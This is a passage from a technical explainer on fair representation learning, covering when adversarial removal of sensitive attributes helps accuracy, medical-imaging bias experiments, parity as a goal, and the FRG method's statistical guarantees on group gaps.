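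The proof divides the record x into features that depend on the label, x_y, and features that depend on the sensitive attribute, x_a. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. The information about the label then has two terms:

I(y; x) = I(y; x_y) + I(y; x_a | x_y)

The second term is what skin colour adds to the diagnosis for someone who can already see the lesion.

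1. A perfectly trained ordinary model stores only what helps it predict y. It stores skin colour only if the second term is positive in the training data, so removal can be effective only in that case.
2. A fair code can depend only on x_y, so it loses the second term. Removal is therefore harmless only if this term is zero in the test data.
3. If the two distributions are the same, the term cannot be positive in one and zero in the other.

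The second step is not always true, because a code can use x_a to cancel a correlation, as in the linear example of Funke and colleagues.

However, the conclusion also follows without this step. If a fair code keeps all the information about y, it determines the probability of y given the record, so this probability must be independent of a. An ordinary model that stored only this probability would already have been fair without removing anything.

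Both versions assume an ideal ordinary model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on too little data may pick up irrelevant group features, and that removing them could then help.

Removal can also help if the training data contain a bias that is absent where people will use the model. To test this, Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on five sets of medical images, covering 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They added one of three biases to the training images of one group and tested on unaltered images.

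| Bias | How it could arise | What they did to half of the group's patients with the disease | Effect of adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Doctors diagnose one group later, so the disease looks different | Blurred the images | Better accuracy for the affected group if images reveal the group clearly |
| Prevalence | The disease is rarer in one group's data | Left the images out | Little benefit |
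| Annotation | Hospitals label the groups differently | Labelled them healthy | Little benefit |

With no added bias, removal left accuracy about the same or reduced it in both groups, as the proof predicts.

The harm from removing group information also depended on how easily a model could recognise the group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives AUCs for predicting the group that range from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Removal did most harm where the AUC was low, possibly because the few clues to the group are then mixed up with signs of the disease, so removing the clues also damages those signs.

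These experiments used artificial biases and treated the original images as unbiased, which they may not be. They also used adversarial training of ordinary image classifiers, so a factorised variational autoencoder might behave differently.

The version of Adult that Deka and Sutherland used fits the theory. Income and gender were strongly dependent in the training data and independent in the test data. On the test data, the equalised-odds form of their method had high accuracy and small gaps, and it outperformed the competing methods. These results do not predict how the method would perform in a population where the correlation persists.

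### Parity as a goal in itself

The proof applies when the aim is accurate predictions for every group. Jones and colleagues treat equal approval rates as a separate aim and take no position on which is right. Zemel and colleagues originally designed fair representations to equalise approval rates, and someone who wants that for its own sake can accept the loss of accuracy.

The law can be one reason to want it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, cite the American rule of thumb that one group's hiring rate should be at least 80% of another's. If an employer hires 45% of applicants from one group, it would need to hire at least 36% of applicants from the other.

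Another reason to accept lower accuracy is that the labels may be biased. Chouldechova and Roth point out that crime data record who was arrested, and that police may patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. A model that predicts arrests less accurately is not necessarily worse at predicting crime. The loss of accuracy is easy to measure, but the benefit depends on assumptions about how the data became biased.

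Jones and Glocker make the related point, which they call "no fair lunch", that the same dataset can fit opposite causal explanations. Someone therefore has to decide which links between group and label are unfair before choosing a method. Listing the sensitive attributes does not settle this. If women in a dataset have a disease more often for biological reasons, a diagnosis that ignores sex loses valid evidence.

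### Guarantees on the gap

An organisation that wants parity also needs to know how large the remaining gap could be. FRG, a method Luo and colleagues published in October 2025, lets the user set the largest acceptable Δ_DP (ε) and the permitted probability of exceeding it (δ).

1. FRG sets aside part of the data, 10% of the training set in the experiments.
2. It trains an encoder on the rest. The experiments used a variational autoencoder with a constraint on the estimated gap.
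3. It trains a new adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the finished codes.
4. It applies the adversary to the data it set aside and calculates a confidence interval for the gap between the groups.
5. If the whole interval lies within ε, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It does not test a second encoder on the same data, because repeated attempts would eventually succeed by luck.

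Suppose the held-out data contain 1,000 people from each group, and the adversary predicts "woman" for 52% of women and 48% of men. The measured gap is 4 points. With δ = 0.1, the margin of error is about 3.7 points, so the upper limit on the gap is 7.7 points. The encoder passes if ε is 8 points and fails if ε is 4.

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on Adult, Health and Californian income data, using 20 different training sets for each. With δ = 0.1, FRG kept the gap below ε in at least 90% of the trials and returned an encoder in at least 90%. LAFTR, FCRL and several others exceeded ε more often, especially when the task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself. With only 20 trials, however, even a method with no failures could have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

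FARE was the only competitor that reliably met the limit on all three datasets. It allows only a finite number of different codes, so one can estimate what share of each group receives each code, which makes a guarantee possible without an adversary. But FARE's guaranteed limits were often several times larger than ε, and its predictions tended to be less accurate than FRG's when ε was small.

FRG's guarantee assumes that the people in the data are a random sample of those the encoder will later serve, that the sample is large enough for the confidence interval to be valid, and that the adversary is the best possible one. Luo and colleagues approximate this adversary with a trained network, so if a stronger model can extract more sensitive information from the codes, the true gap may exceed the limit. They considered theoretical bounds that do not need an adversary, but found them too loose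 to be useful.

FRG's encoder also takes the sensitive attribute as an input, so a lender would have to ask applicants for it. The test does not require the encoder to use the attribute, and one could apply the test to a Flexibly Fair VAE after deleting coordinates. Three attributes allow seven possible deletions. Being 90% confident in all of them would require a confidence level of about 98.6% for each test, which would widen the margin in the example from 3.7 to 5.5 points.

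Small subgroups are a greater obstacle. Luo and colleagues extended FRG to attributes with more than two values and tested it on marital status, which has five, using limits between 16 and 48 points. If each value were instead a combination of attributes, two subgroups might have only 20 people each in the held-out data, and the margin of error for the gap between them would be about 27 points.
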